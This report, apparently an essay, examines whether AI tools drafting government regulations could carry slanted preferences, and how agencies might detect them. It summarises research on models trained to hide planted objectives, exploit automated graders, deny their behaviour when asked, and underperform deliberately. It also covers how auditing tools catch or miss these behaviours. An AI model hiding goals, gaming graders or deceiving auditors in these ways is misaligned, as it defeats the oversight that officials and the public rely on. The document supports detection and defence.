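Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it. An official who shares a model's preference may therefore be the least likely to notice it.

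Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. The effect on what they wrote was clear both among people who finished in under 160 seconds and among those who took four to six minutes, though it was nearly twice as large in the faster group. The participants were paid volunteers writing about an easy subject, with nothing at stake. A pipeline lawyer would know the subject better and have more reason to be careful, but might also have to read 200 pages on a tight deadline.

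Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers later ran two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, even when people were warned about the bias. So a notice at the top of a draft warning the official that AI can be biased would probably achieve little.

Other work suggests that covert persuasion has limits. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

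*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which chatbots that argued openly were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive, so an agency that changes models may change how convincing its preambles sound.

The stealth trial is less reassuring about officials' drafts than about their opinions. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had a much larger effect on what people wrote than on what they believed afterwards. If an official overlooks the crew-inspection clause, operators will get more time even if the model hasn't persuaded the official that they deserve it. An agency should therefore check the text for slant rather than ask its staff whether they feel influenced.

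### Searching for a planted preference

If someone deliberately trained a preference into a model, it could be harder to find, because they might also have trained the model to hide it. Researchers study this by training a preference into a model and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed automated graders would reward, even when this made its answers worse. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

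Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 56 models and an AI investigator in place of people. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model and trained the model not to confess it. The behaviours included scepticism about laws regulating AI, self-promotion and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, all of which would matter in a model that drafts regulations.

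The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| What the investigator could do | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Also read the results of a standard set of automated tests | 30.9% |
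| Also push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Also supply the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also have the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Also have the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

Extra access sometimes made things worse, because the investigator followed false leads. For instance, when pushed towards honesty, models often reported faults they didn't have. The three most successful tools used a varied set of prompts written by another model. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat.

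Results also depended heavily on how the model learned the behaviour. Some models learned it from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing, which penalised admissions directly. (Google's accidental penalty on admitted shortcuts had a similar effect.) On these example-trained models, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

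In a case close to what an agency might face, the investigator found a planted bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model, but in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools. The higher rate overstates how well the tools would do on an unfamiliar model, because Sheshadri and colleagues had used this same model while developing them.

A method from November 2026, which retrains a limited part of a model to bring out hidden behaviour, did better on a narrower test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened smaller versions of 13 AuditBench models and kept seven. Each had to show its planted behaviour in more than half its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. The method worked on all seven. But the six rejected models may be closer to the real problem,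 since a slant that helps a lobbyist might appear in only one draft out of ten.

Access would be a problem for many agencies. An agency that rents a model through a commercial service can chat with it but usually can't retrain it, inspect its internal activity or see its training data. A stronger investigator than Haiku would probably learn more from chat alone. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite another study in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

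The investigators in these studies also knew there was something to find. An agency would not know this, and if its model were sound, nine wrong guesses out of ten would be a serious nuisance.

### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms matter most when slanted drafts are rare. Nobody knows how rare they are, but assume that 1 per cent of drafts are slanted. A test catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 drafts:

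| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 slanted drafts | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 sound drafts | 495 | 9,405 |

The share of alarms that are right is

90 / (90 + 495) = 0.15

so about 85 per cent of the flagged drafts are sound. If a lawyer spends two hours on each alarm, finding the 90 slanted drafts takes 1,170 hours, or 13 hours apiece. That may be worth paying for a rule on gas leaks but not for every correction to an address. An agency that treated each alarm as proof would mostly be accusing honest drafters.

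A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. With the same error rates and fully independent errors, both tests would flag 81 slanted drafts and about 25 sound ones, so 77 per cent of the drafts flagged by both would be slanted. Real tests are unlikely to be that independent. For example, a sound rule with an unusual exemption would probably trigger both.

A slanted model is easier to detect than a slanted draft. Suppose one model writes 200 drafts. If they are all sound, the test should flag about ten, though chance will typically move that number by about three. If a tenth of them are slanted, it should flag about 27, far more than chance would explain. The agency would then have good reason to investigate the model, even though it couldn't be sure about any particular draft. But if only two of the 200 were slanted, the expected number of flags would rise from ten to less than 12,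 which is too small a change to notice.

### Four checks on a draft

One inexpensive check is to give several models the same instruction and evidence, then list where their drafts differ. If four drafts start the clock at the first alarm and one waits for a crew, someone should ask why. This can reveal a fault peculiar to one model, but not a bias that all the models learned from similar text. It can also fail in a less obvious way when tools with different names use the same model. The Transportation Department's drafting tool and SweetREX, for example, both rely on Gemini.

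The comparison can also isolate the effect of a prompt. If Gemini recommended deleting 30 per cent of HUD's sections under a neutral prompt and 60 per cent under SweetREX's, the difference would come from the instructions rather than Google's training.

A reviewer can also record who gains from each clause of the draft and compare the results with the official's instruction. In the altered leak rule, operators would gain from the definition, the exemption and the preamble. This check can expose a requirement to buy the model developer's product, and it doesn't require proof of intent. Its weakness is that every clause helps someone, so only gains that the instruction doesn't explain deserve attention. An official who wants to spare small utilities, for example, should expect many clauses to benefit them.

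An agency could also require the drafting model to list its choices, including those the official left open, and give a reason and evidence for each. Someone would then have to approve "confirmed discovery" as a listed item, rather than having to notice it in the middle of a sentence. However, a model can give a plausible reason for almost anything, and that reason may not be what produced the text. A reviewer should use the list to find choices, then check the evidence separately. The requirement should also be equally demanding for choices in either direction, unlike the one on HUD's form.

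The remaining check is disclosure. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher suggests that members of the public use the comment process to ask agencies how they used AI. Ascher's organisation did this with a proposed rule on the job status of some career civil servants. It asked about the product, any special training, the prompts, the outputs, what staff did with them, and whether anyone outside the agency had been involved.

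The legal argument rests on agencies' duty to explain their computer models and on courts' expectation that agencies will reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule. Ascher concedes that this may not cover every use of AI. But if a public comment makes the argument, the agency probably has to give a reasoned answer, which is more than the public can get from an inventory that leaves a tool out.

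Publishing the prompt would have revealed SweetREX's criteria and threshold while people could still comment on them. But officials may write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read every exchange, and a lobbyist who knows the prompt could tailor evidence to it. An agency could reduce the first problem by publishing only the standing instructions and the prompts that produced text in the proposed rule.

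Outsiders can't detect slanted training from a prompt, though. They would also need to know which version of the model the agency used, what evidence it received and what it wrote before anyone edited the draft. They could then give the same instruction to that model and others, and check whether "confirmed discovery" keeps appearing.
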